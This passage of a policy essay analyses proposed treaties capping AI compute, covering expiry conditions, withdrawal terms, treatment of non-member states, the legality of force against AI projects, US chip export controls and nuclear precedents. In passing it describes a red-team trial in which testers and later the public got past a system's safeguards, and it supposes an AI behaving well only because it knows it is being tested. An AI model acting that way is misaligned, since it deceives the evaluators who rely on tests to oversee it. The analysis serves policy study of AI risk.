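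A fixed end date is easy to check, but it has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Companies that expect the cap to lapse can also spend its last years preparing for a rush. Incidents are nearly as easy to count (Finke cites a repository that recorded 370 in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors), but a clean record with permitted models is weak evidence that forbidden ones would be safe. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also stage incidents. If lifting the cap requires a particular country to take part in the joint project, that country can keep the cap in place for as long as it likes by refusing to join.

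Only progress in preparedness gets a high grade for accuracy. Finke uses "preparedness" to mean both research into making AI safe and society's ability to cope with its effects. In one version, a council of experts would estimate the chance of extinction with and without the cap. Governments might resent being bound by that estimate, especially if they worried more about unemployment than the experts did. In another, the council would have a list of problems to tick off as they are solved, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. The list might include building AI systems that come with mathematical proofs of safety, or models whose outputs researchers can explain completely from the concepts inside them.

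A treaty body might also require that a system withstand attack before it raises the cap. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded on individual test cases, but no tester succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. A treaty body that had relied on the first result would have raised the cap too early.

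Finke thinks governments that fear AI about as much as their predecessors feared nuclear war in the 1960s should care most about accuracy when choosing a preparedness test, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He doesn't choose a test himself, and instead proposes a two-stage approach based on the ozone treaties. In 1985 states mainly promised to research the problem, and two years later they agreed to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. For AI, he would impose the limits immediately and settle the conditions for lifting them later.

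The agreement he recommends would set up a new organisation and give it five years to propose those conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social upheaval. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

Finke's treaty is a good answer to the fear of procedural permanence because its cap expires after five years unless the members agree on something, whereas deadlock under a treaty of unlimited duration keeps the limits in place. A country that wants to keep the cap therefore has to persuade the rest. However, one impatient country could end the cap by rejecting every proposal, and Finke suggests that a subset of members could decide if unanimity looked too unlikely. His deadline also applies only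 to the first stage. If the members agreed on very demanding conditions in the fifth year, the cap would continue until somebody met them, which might never happen.

The four-month notice period is based on the quickest completed build of a frontier data centre, which took about that long, so a member that saw an outsider starting one could leave in time to stay ahead. It is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, so a treaty that covered nearly the whole world would be the hardest to leave.

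### Who could loosen the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues are vaguer about what would end a freeze. Their possible conditions include a good track record in alignment research, a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious, globally monitored AI project. They add that leaders may first want to deal with unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability. A cap kept in place until all of this happened could last a very long time.

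They favor a long halt because they think a five-year halt might cut the risk substantially and might still fall short, while leaders could always shorten a long halt if they later judged it safe. But the conditions for ending the halt appear only in the accompanying discussion. The draft's closing articles, where a government's lawyers would look for such conditions, contain none and provide for an agreement of unlimited duration.

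Whether leaders could shorten the halt depends on the voting rules. Lasting changes to the compute limits and amendments to the articles both need a consensus of the Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. Other members may recommend amendments, and the Council must invite them to a review conference every three years, but it doesn't have to adopt what they suggest. If the United States and China agreed, they could quickly lift the cap over the objections of everyone else, though either could keep it in place by refusing.

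The treaty's limits are easier to tighten than to loosen, at least at first. The Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical staff, can immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of chip clusters and the boundaries of banned research if waiting would pose a security risk. These changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. It is hard to think of an emergency that would require larger training runs, so this power would almost always be used to tighten the rules. The article does not bar the Director-General from reissuing the order on day thirty-one. A Council member could presumably veto the repeat, though the draft does not make clear whether a veto takes effect within the thirty days.

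The technical staff can also halt a whole class of training runs if monitoring reveals worrying behaviour. But they can grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, including for runs above the cap, as long as no Council member vetoes them. A country that wanted a large medical model might therefore get one without any change to the cap.

After thirty days, a veto can stop a country from raising the limit and can also stop its rivals from lowering it to offset better methods. Deadlock would therefore keep the limit in place more reliably than it would freeze AI, because better methods could still improve AI under the same limit.

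The companion draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* spreads the power more widely. Its fifteen-member council decides technical changes by a majority of those voting and needs only ten members present, so six votes could be enough to raise the compute limit. This would make the treaty fairly easy to loosen, but its main text would be almost impossible to amend because any single party can block a change.

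### Leaving with nothing

Both drafts let a member withdraw on the grounds the NPT allows, with twelve months' notice. The MIRI draft requires the withdrawing member to use that year to surrender or permanently disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every chip cluster above the small-cluster limit. The member must also help the other members confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves.

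Even after a country withdraws, the treaty's remaining members may, under the draft, take "Protective Actions" against it if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues admit that their conditions for withdrawal go beyond what they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses. They also mention tougher options, including kill switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them.

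This is the strongest support for the first premise in any of the drafts. A departing government would regain its legal freedom just as it lost the equipment needed to use it. Finke's four months are meant to let a member leave in time to compete, whereas MIRI's twelve are meant to prevent that.

The MIRI team limits withdrawal because a country that left with its data centres intact could build superintelligence, and a single such exit could defeat the purpose of the agreement. But the limits also make withdrawal less useful to a country that joined in good faith and later concluded that the danger was exaggerated. The terms would probably bind small members most firmly, since it is doubtful that anybody could make the United States or China hand over its chips.

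### Why governments might never lift a pause

Rules for ending a cap don't help if governments are too frightened to use them. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous but disagreed about what a "pause" meant and whether it would help. Some opponents of a pause worry that a temporary one would become an indefinite ban without anyone choosing it.

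Temporary freezes have led to lasting bans before. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, the German government shut down its older nuclear reactors for what was meant to be three months. The suspension became part of a complete phase-out, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. The nuclear powers' 1958 moratorium on weapons tests was interrupted, but it was followed by a 1963 treaty that still bans tests above ground. Many countries also ban human cloning, and those bans show no sign of ending.

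Other pauses ended quickly. Biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them under safety guidelines after a conference at Asilomar in California the following year. Nobody has counted enough cases to say how often a pause becomes permanent, and the memorable examples of either outcome may not be typical. The German case is also less clear because Germany had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002.

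Some features of AI would make a freeze unusually hard to end. Biologists could assess a DNA experiment by observing the altered organism, but an advanced AI system might behave well during a test because it could tell it was being tested. A government that demanded proof of safety could therefore wait for decades. Ending the freeze could also become more alarming with time. If chips and methods kept improving during the freeze, developers might jump far ahead as soon as it ended, which would give a cautious government another reason to wait. Workers might also support the freeze to protect their jobs, a reason unrelated to its original purpose.

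Supporters can answer some of this. Governments could lift a freeze gradually, either by approving one kind of system at a time as experts became confident about it, or by slowly raising the compute limit, as Finke suggests. The MIRI draft's research ban would also reduce the jump when the freeze ended, though countries would then have more lost research to make up.

Supporters of a pause also argue more generally that governments can reverse it, unlike a catastrophe. This is a strong reason to wait when waiting might reveal whether the technology is safe. It is a much weaker reason for a permanent ban, because the argument depends on someone eventually reviewing the evidence and being willing to let development resume. A pause isn't fully reversible either, since some patients would die before it ended, and the surveillance needed to enforce a long one could do lasting damage to a country's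 politics.

### How good the review has to be

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose a technology has a 10% chance of being unsafe. If it is safe, developing it now is worth 100 and developing it after a delay is worth 80. If it is unsafe, developing it causes a loss of 1,000.

Developing it now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10.

A permanent ban is worth 0, since nobody gains or loses anything. Now suppose governments delay and then carry out a perfect review, approving the technology if it is safe and banning it otherwise. That is worth

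0.9 × 80 = 72.

So a delay with a perfect review easily beats both alternatives. Real reviewers make mistakes. If they approve an unsafe technology with probability q, the delay is worth

72 − 0.1 × q × 1,000 = 72 − 100q.

The permanent ban is better only if reviewers would approve more than 72% of unsafe technologies (q > 0.72). On these numbers, anyone who expects even a moderately competent review should prefer a temporary cap to a permanent one.

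The answer changes a good deal with the 10%:

| Chance that the technology is unsafe | Value of developing now | Value of delay with perfect review | When delay is the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 79.2 | Never |
| 5% | 45 | 76 | q below 0.62 |
| 10% | −10 | 72 | q below 0.72 |
| 20% | −120 | 64 | q below 0.32 |
| 50% | −450 | 40 | q below 0.08 |

If the risk that the technology is unsafe is 1%, even a perfect review isn't worth the wait. At 5%, the main alternative to a delay is immediate development. From 10% upwards, it is a permanent ban, and reviewers have to be more and more reliable to justify ever lifting the cap. The assumed harm from an unsafe technology matters just as much. If that harm were 10,000 instead of 1,000, with the risk back at 10%, a permanent ban would be the best option once q passed 0.072. People who think the harm would be human extinction would choose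 a far larger number, which is why some of them would accept a permanent ban.

Political permanence is the opposite mistake, in which reviewers reject a technology that is safe. Say they do this with probability r. At a 10% risk the delay is then worth

72(1 − r) − 100q.

If frightened officials reject everything, r is 1 and q is 0, and the delay is worth the same as a permanent ban. That is still better than developing now at a 10% risk, which is worth −10. At a 5% risk, developing now is worth 45, and a delay with no dangerous approvals is better only if r is below about 0.41. So people who think the danger is fairly small have the most reason to worry that a pause would never end, and those who put it at 10% or more have much less.

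The model leaves out a lot. It treats the delay as one fixed period, but after several decades the 80 might be close to zero for people alive today. Safety research during the delay could make the technology less dangerous, which would favour waiting. Outsiders might develop the technology despite a ban, and enforcement would take resources, so a ban wouldn't be worth exactly 0. The model also treats q as independent of how dangerous the technology is, but the most dangerous AI systems may be the best at passing tests. Finally, it adds up everybody's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person, so a delay worth 72 to the world could still leave a particular country worse off.

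## How a treaty affects states that have not joined

The second premise of the lock-out objection is that the limit constrains states that did not consent to it. This is mostly false in law, but under the MIRI draft it would be mostly true in practice, because members could refuse to sell chips to outsiders and could sabotage or even bomb their data centres. These measures would work much better against some outsiders than others.

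### Treaties and third states

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty gives a state that has not joined it, called a "third state", neither duties nor rights without that state's consent. Under Article 35, a third state takes on a duty only if the treaty's members intend to create it and the third state expressly accepts it in writing. Changing that duty later normally requires the consent of the members and the third state under Article 37. A third state can acquire a right more easily, because Article 36 presumes that it accepts a benefit until it indicates otherwise.

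Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state that has not joined it unless that state consents. The scholarly commentary *Article 34* traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, but adds that it is not absolute. *Treaties and Third States* (1975) says the convention's strict requirement of consent prevailed over more flexible ideas that some lawyers favoured at the time.

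Article 38 allows a treaty rule to bind states that have not consented to it if the rule also becomes customary international law. This happens when states generally follow the rule and regard it as a legal duty. But a state that persistently objected while the custom was forming can usually stay exempt.

Customary international law would probably be slow to extend an AI cap to states that have not joined the treaty. The NPT covers nearly every state and is more than fifty years old, yet few lawyers would claim that customary law forbids India, Pakistan or Israel to possess nuclear weapons. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found no comprehensive customary ban even on using them.

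### What the Security Council can impose

The UN Security Council can act much faster because every member state has already agreed, under Article 25 of the UN Charter, to carry out the Council's decisions. That includes decisions made decades after the state joined.

In April 2004 the Council used this power to adopt Resolution 1540, which requires all states to refuse support to terrorists and other non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such groups and control exports of related materials. The resolution gave India, Pakistan and Israel binding non-proliferation duties even though they had not joined the NPT. Pakistan, which had a seat on the Council that year, argued during the negotiations that the Council should not legislate for the world, but it voted for the resolution.

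Resolution 1540 did not limit the arsenals of states outside the NPT. The Security Council came closer to doing so in 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, when it called on both countries in Resolution 1172 to stop developing them. But it did not use its binding powers, and neither country complied.

A UN Security Council resolution could make an AI cap binding on states that had rejected it. It would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The other 188 UN members have no veto, so they could be bound by a cap they had never signed. No Council resolution has imposed such a cap, so for now a non-party would have no duty to obey one.

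### How the MIRI draft treats outsiders

The draft would constrain outsiders even without such a resolution. Under Article I, only members may own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, could contribute to superintelligence. Members also promise to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders from building it.

Article VI turns this into export rules. By default, members must refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment for making them, to non-members, but must approve chip sales to other members. A member that wants to buy chip-making equipment needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, as a precaution against it building factories and then leaving the treaty.

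The draft treaty also affects ordinary electronics. Members may sell other advanced chips to outsiders only if the treaty's technical staff authorise and track the sale. The draft counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a 28-nanometre process or newer, which includes the processors in modern phones and many other products. The draft sets no presumption against these sales, but a non-party's electronics industry would depend on permission from an organisation in which it had no vote.

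Even with export rules in place, researchers in a non-member country could still rent chips in a member country and use them over the internet, although inspectors would check that they kept to the training limits. They could also use existing AI models through the developers' online services. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban both "if need be". Banning both would be a large step, because the non-member would lose AI that its hospitals and businesses already used, as well as the chance to build something better.

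Article X encourages members to spy on AI projects in non-party countries, using satellites, intercepted signals and other intelligence methods. It doesn't require them to, because Scher and colleagues expect fear of superintelligence to be enough motivation. Members must also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A scientist who exposed a secret project in a non-party country could probably claim asylum, since the clause covers any activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction.

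If these measures fail, Article XII permits "Protective Actions". A member should normally try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first, but it may skip them in an emergency. It may then sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy AI hardware by military force. The draft sets some limits on this:

- The member needs credible evidence that the target is working towards superintelligence or is about to start.
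- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must keep harm to civilians as low as practicable.
- The member must publicly explain its purpose and say what would make it stop.
- It may not use the action to change a government, take resources or annex territory.

The member decides for itself whether the evidence is good enough. The Executive Council reviews that decision, but the article does not require the review to take place before any bombing.

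The draft also requires less evidence than it seems to, because it presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits, including a non-member, is trying to build superintelligence. A non-member that trained a medical model on 390 H100s for slightly more than a month could therefore be presumed to be building superintelligence. Members can ask the technical staff for an exemption, but the draft has no procedure for non-members to ask for one.

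The draft therefore holds states that have not joined to a limit they never accepted, and backs that limit with force. This clause supports the second premise more than any other in the published proposals.

### Why refusing to sell chips would work

A refusal to sell is more effective when the buyer has few alternatives, and few companies can supply the parts of an advanced AI chip. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, mostly with a process that perhaps two or three of its plants can run. Two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory, another essential component. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

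A treaty wouldn't need many members to control the chip supply. The United States, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan could together cut off nearly every other country, as long as China also agreed. China is the main exception because it has an emerging chip industry of its own, which is one reason the draft makes it a founding power.

Most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and China would object to its signing, so Scher and colleagues propose copying its position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it admits international nuclear inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The whole AI agreement would therefore depend on Taiwan's cooperation even though Taiwan wouldn't be a party to it.

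A non-party that was refused chips would have few legal remedies. No general rule of international law obliges a country to sell its technology. If the non-party belonged to the World Trade Organization, it could complain that export bans break trade rules, but the treaty's members would reply that those rules let states protect their essential security interests. The complaint seems unlikely to succeed, and winning it wouldn't get the country the chips.

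### Whether members could lawfully use force

The UN Charter generally forbids states to use force against each other. Article 51 preserves their right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the draft relies on it to justify Protective Actions. But training an AI model is not an armed attack, and its developer might not intend to harm anybody.

Lawyers disagree about how early a state may defend itself. Some read Article 51 literally and say a state must wait for the attack to begin. Others accept *anticipatory* self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state in the early 1840s. After British forces destroyed the steamer *Caroline*, he argued that the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming and leave no time to deliberate. *Preventive* self-defence, against a danger that might develop later, has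 much less support. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. The American government argued for a broader right in 2002. Two years later, a panel of senior figures appointed by the UN secretary-general rejected that argument and told states to take such cases to the Council.

The MIRI draft falls on the preventive side. It uses the word "imminently" to describe the start of a forbidden project, whereas Webster's test required the attack itself to be imminent.

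Supporters could answer that the old tests rely on a state having a later chance to act. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British government, proposed in 2012 that one factor in deciding whether an attack is imminent should be whether the state will have another chance to defend itself effectively. If a superintelligent system could escape control as soon as somebody built it, the last chance might come during training. This is a serious argument for acting before an attack, provided the project is close to superintelligence.

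Self-defense is a poor argument for attacking a project that has merely crossed the draft treaty's compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025, and none of them caused a catastrophe. A government could hardly claim that bombing the next such project was its last chance to save itself. The low limit makes sense as a safety margin among states that have agreed to it, but crossing it is not a sound reason for war against a state that hasn't.

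The members also can't solve the problem by agreement among themselves. In Article XII they promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression. That promise might bind a member that was attacked, but it doesn't bind a non-party, which never made it. Article 103 of the UN Charter also provides that duties under the Charter override those in any other treaty.

States have sometimes carried out attacks of this sort even when their legality was doubtful. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

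These precedents are of limited use for predicting how members would treat outsiders, since Iran and Iraq were both parties to the NPT when they were attacked. India and Pakistan, which never joined, built their weapons without anyone bombing their facilities. Governments seem to have chosen targets based on hostility, military weakness and the risk of retaliation, and to have given little weight to treaty membership. An AI treaty might well work the same way, in which case a small outsider without allies would face far more risk from Article XII than a nuclear-armed one.

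### Two precedents: India and the ozone treaty

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for selling it. Each government applies the rules through its own export laws rather than under a treaty, so they impose no legal duty on the customer. In 1992 the group began requiring customers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to open all their nuclear facilities to inspection, which India refused to do.

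The embargo did not stop India from testing more weapons in 1998, but it held back the country's civilian programme, which had to develop its own reactors and ran short of uranium in the 2000s. In September 2008, after a long American campaign, the group exempted India from the full-inspection rule. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, accept inspections of the civilian ones and continue its voluntary halt to testing. It could then import reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons and staying outside the NPT, whose moral legitimacy it had always disputed.

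The Indian case partly supports the lock-out objection and partly weakens it. Suppliers restricted exports to India for 34 years under rules it had never accepted, which reduced its electricity supply as well as its access to military materials. But they eventually lifted the restriction, although India had neither joined the treaty nor disarmed. India got this exemption because the United States wanted it as a partner. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and hasn't received it. A country outside an AI treaty could also hope for an exemption some day, but a large country with powerful friends would have a much better chance of getting one.

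The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, dealt with outsiders more systematically. Members had to stop importing these chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They later restricted trade in some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. This removed two reasons for staying out, because non-members couldn't profit by selling the chemicals to members or count on members for supplies.

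By 2009 every UN member state had joined. The trade ban was not the only reason, since poorer countries also received extra time and money and industry developed substitutes fairly quickly. But the case is good evidence that restrictions on outsiders can work mainly by persuading them to join. If every state joins, the second premise applies to no one. Scher and colleagues hope for much the same result, because only members could make and own AI chips without provoking a response. Finke also thinks pressure from members would probably bring in every state able to host frontier AI development.

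However, the protocol had a safeguard that the MIRI draft lacks. If a meeting of the members found that an outsider was fully obeying the limits, members could trade with it as though it had joined. This let a government object to the treaty, or put off ratifying it, without losing its supplies. Under the MIRI draft, a country that respected every AI limit but didn't sign would still face a presumption against selling it chips. The draft already makes a special arrangement for Taiwan, so it could accommodate such a country too. Extending that arrangement to any outsider that accepted inspections would weaken the objection that the treaty locks countries out, with little loss of safety.

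Consent given under an embargo is also less voluntary. A country without chlorofluorocarbons could find another refrigerant, but AI chips have no comparable substitute, so a government might sign an AI treaty because it had no tolerable alternative. It would then legally be a willing member, and the second premise would no longer apply to it. It could still object to the pressure as unfair.

### Could outsiders overtake the members?

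Some critics of a cap fear the opposite outcome, in which law-abiding members stop and a less careful country overtakes them. This objection and the lock-out objection can't both be right about the same country, because an outsider won't overtake the members if they can keep chips and methods from it. But both objections could be right about different countries, with most outsiders losing access while one or two pull ahead.

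A country outside the treaty could quickly build better models than the members' new ones. Under the draft's efficiency assumptions, 32 H100s running for a year perform about 10²⁴ operations, so a country with more chips than that could use more compute than any permitted training run. But members could keep using models trained before the treaty, some of which took hundreds of times more compute, and the outsider would have to beat those to overtake the members.

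How long that takes depends on its chips and on how fast its methods improve. Suppose the best existing model took F operations to train, the outsider's chips can perform C operations in a year, and better methods divide the compute needed by g each year. A year-long training run will be enough to match the old model after

t = ln(F ÷ C) ÷ ln g

years. With an invented but plausible value of 5 × 10²⁶ for F, the results are:

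| Outsider's chips | Methods improve 1.1× a year | 3× a year | 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 53 years | 4.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 29 years | 2.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 5 years | 5 months | 2.5 months |

(The training run itself would add another year.)

Where progress is slow, a small stock of chips is nearly useless. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last only a few years, so a state outside the treaty that couldn't replace them would run out of working chips long before a 29-year wait ended. At the usual estimates of progress, three to ten times a year, even a thousand chips would be enough within a few years, and an embargo that began after a country had bought them would come too late.

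But those estimates describe a world in which thousands of researchers share their results. Under the MIRI draft's research ban, an outsider would have to make the discoveries alone, so its rate of progress might be much closer to the left-hand column. If the treaty capped only compute, the outsider could use everything the members published and would stay near the columns on the right. Members therefore have much more reason to fear being overtaken under a compute cap alone than under the MIRI draft.

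Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give outsiders a head start that an embargo can't remove. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively, several times the proposed limit. Members could do only a little further training on such models, while an outsider could do as much as its chips allowed and could also use the models to generate training data. This would narrow the gap most if developers kept releasing models close to the frontier until the treaty began. It wouldn't by itself enable a country to surpass the best models whose weights companies keep secret.

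The remaining uncertainty is whether an embargo would hold. Existing controls have gaps. Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips* recounts reports that Chinese companies had got round American restrictions, partly through South-East Asia. Much of what gets through goes to China, a huge buyer with money and engineers. If China helped enforce the embargo, smugglers would lose their best customer, and the remaining outsiders would find it harder to assemble thousands of chips. If China stayed out, the members would probably fail to hold it back, because it could make its own chips and is, by Finke's estimate, only about seven months behind the United States.

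On balance, a treaty that included both countries and started before outsiders had built up large stocks would be more likely to lock those outsiders out than to let them win. A treaty without China would have nearly the opposite effect. Members would also watch for any outsider that came close to winning, and the MIRI draft would allow them to attack that outsider's data centres.

### What outsiders face without a treaty

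The United States already decides who may buy most advanced AI chips, and it doesn't need the buyers' consent. Even without a treaty, then, some countries can't buy all the AI technology they can afford. People who object that a treaty would lock countries out tend to compare it with a world in which every country can.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. By November 2026 its rules required licences for exports to about 40 countries, and for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or certain other states, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

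In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to go much further with its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given eighteen close partners unlimited access to chips. Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work* explains that most other countries would have had a cap equivalent to nearly 50,000 H100s through 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 would not have counted towards the cap, and approved companies could have obtained more. The rule also covered the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration dropped it on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so it was never enforced. The administration argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation.

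Export controls on China also loosened for a time. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. One condition in the Federal Register notice was that shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States.

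In November 2026 the US government tightened its controls again and extended them to rented computing. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that gives companies from China or other restricted countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can also cover chips that a foreign data centre installed earlier, if the owner later starts renting them to those companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials had previously advised that export controls did not apply to cloud computing.

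The same rule requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the American government suspects that buyers there may pass them on. Friendly countries can suffer too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that lack prior approval. Governments also change their own laws to avoid restrictions. In July 2025, while facing a threatened 25% American tariff, Malaysia began to require permits for American AI chips entering or leaving the country. An analyst whom Wong quotes thought the trade ministry wanted to avoid becoming a target of chip controls.

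These controls serve a different purpose from a cap, and the amounts show it:

| Limit | Size | Time to reach the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster in the MIRI draft | 16 H100s | 2 years |
| Computing rented to Chinese companies under the November 2026 rule | About 750 H100s | 16 days |
| Small orders exempt from the Diffusion Rule's caps | About 1,700 H100s | 1 week |
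| Country cap in the Diffusion Rule | About 50,000 H100s | 6 hours |

Because American officials have tried to preserve a lead over rivals, they could let most countries have enough chips to train models far above the MIRI ceiling. A country that had not joined the MIRI agreement would get almost no chips.

The United States can also withdraw finished AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company believed was a narrow method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that posed little danger. Anthropic shut both models down for everybody because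 it couldn't otherwise be sure of complying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed the order. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* described it as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind.

The government relented within three weeks. It first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls had eased enough to restore Fable worldwide. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company promised to give federal authorities early access to future models for testing. Foreign governments had no formal part in either decision. The episode did little lasting harm because it was brief and other models remained available,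 but it showed that allies can lose access to a leading AI system overnight even without a treaty.

A treaty would therefore change which countries lose access to AI chips, and on what terms. China, the main target of American controls today, would help run the MIRI agreement. Most other countries can currently buy AI chips without an American licence. They would be much worse off if they stayed outside the agreement, but they could regain access by joining and accepting the cap. Countries subject to the American controls have no similar standing offer.

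## Which useful technology a cap would rule out

The third premise of the lock-out objection is that a cap would rule out useful technology as well as dangerous technology. Supporters of a cap can reply that a treaty can separate the two, as nuclear agreements allow power stations and forbid bombs. The nuclear example gives this reply only limited support, because civilian and military uses of nuclear technology overlap, and most states have agreed to give up one peaceful use altogether.

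### Reactors and enrichment

On paper, the NPT lets countries that give up nuclear weapons keep civilian nuclear technology. Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" of all parties to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they keep their promises about weapons. Parties must also help each other with equipment, materials and knowledge.

The overlap comes from the fuel. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, and bombs typically use about 90%. Engineers raise the share by enrichment, usually in centrifuges, and the same machines can make either product. They measure the effort in units of separative work:

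S = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x ÷ (1 − x)).

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and natural uranium, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. If the waste contains 0.3% uranium-235, producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 193 units of work. About two thirds of that work is done by the time the uranium reaches 4%, and about nine tenths by 20%. A country with a large stock of ordinary reactor fuel has therefore already done most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb.

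Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the right to peaceful nuclear energy but doesn't mention enrichment, and governments have argued for decades about whether the right includes it. Iran says it does, and the United States has generally disagreed. In 2015, they and several other powers agreed that Iran could enrich uranium under inspection, with a limit of 3.67% for fifteen years. So the nuclear system does separate permitted from forbidden technology, but governments had to negotiate the boundary and inspectors have to monitor it.

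### Peaceful nuclear explosions

States once hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig harbours and canals and to break up rock to release natural gas. A device that can do this is also a bomb, so the NPT forbids non-nuclear states to own one, even for peaceful purposes. Article V instead promised them the benefits of peaceful explosions, which the nuclear powers would make available without discrimination and at a price that excluded research and development.

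The United States tested peaceful nuclear explosions in Project Plowshare, which ran 27 tests between 1961 and 1973. The Sedan test of 1962 dug a crater about 390 metres wide in the Nevada desert and spread a great deal of fallout. Three later tests released natural gas, but it was slightly radioactive and nobody wanted to buy it. The Soviet Union set off about 120 explosions between 1965 and 1988 to make a reservoir, create underground storage cavities, put out burning gas wells and study the deep structure of the earth's crust. No explosion was ever carried out for a non-nuclear state under Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

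The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. China wanted an exemption for peaceful explosions but settled for a review clause. Under Article VIII, a conference ten years after the treaty takes effect must consider allowing peaceful underground explosions if any member asks. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and members would then have to adopt an amendment that ruled out any military benefit. A single member could block that amendment.

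The treaty is not in force because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The ten-year period before the review has therefore not begun. In practice, states stopped peaceful explosions because they lost interest and have observed voluntary halts to testing.

The world seems to have lost little by giving up peaceful nuclear explosions. Excavators can dig harbours, and gas companies later learned to break up rock with high-pressure water instead. The Soviet use of nuclear explosions to put out gas-well fires was more useful, but it hardly justifies keeping a worldwide market in nuclear explosives. The best remaining use may be deflecting an asteroid, which nobody has needed to do yet.

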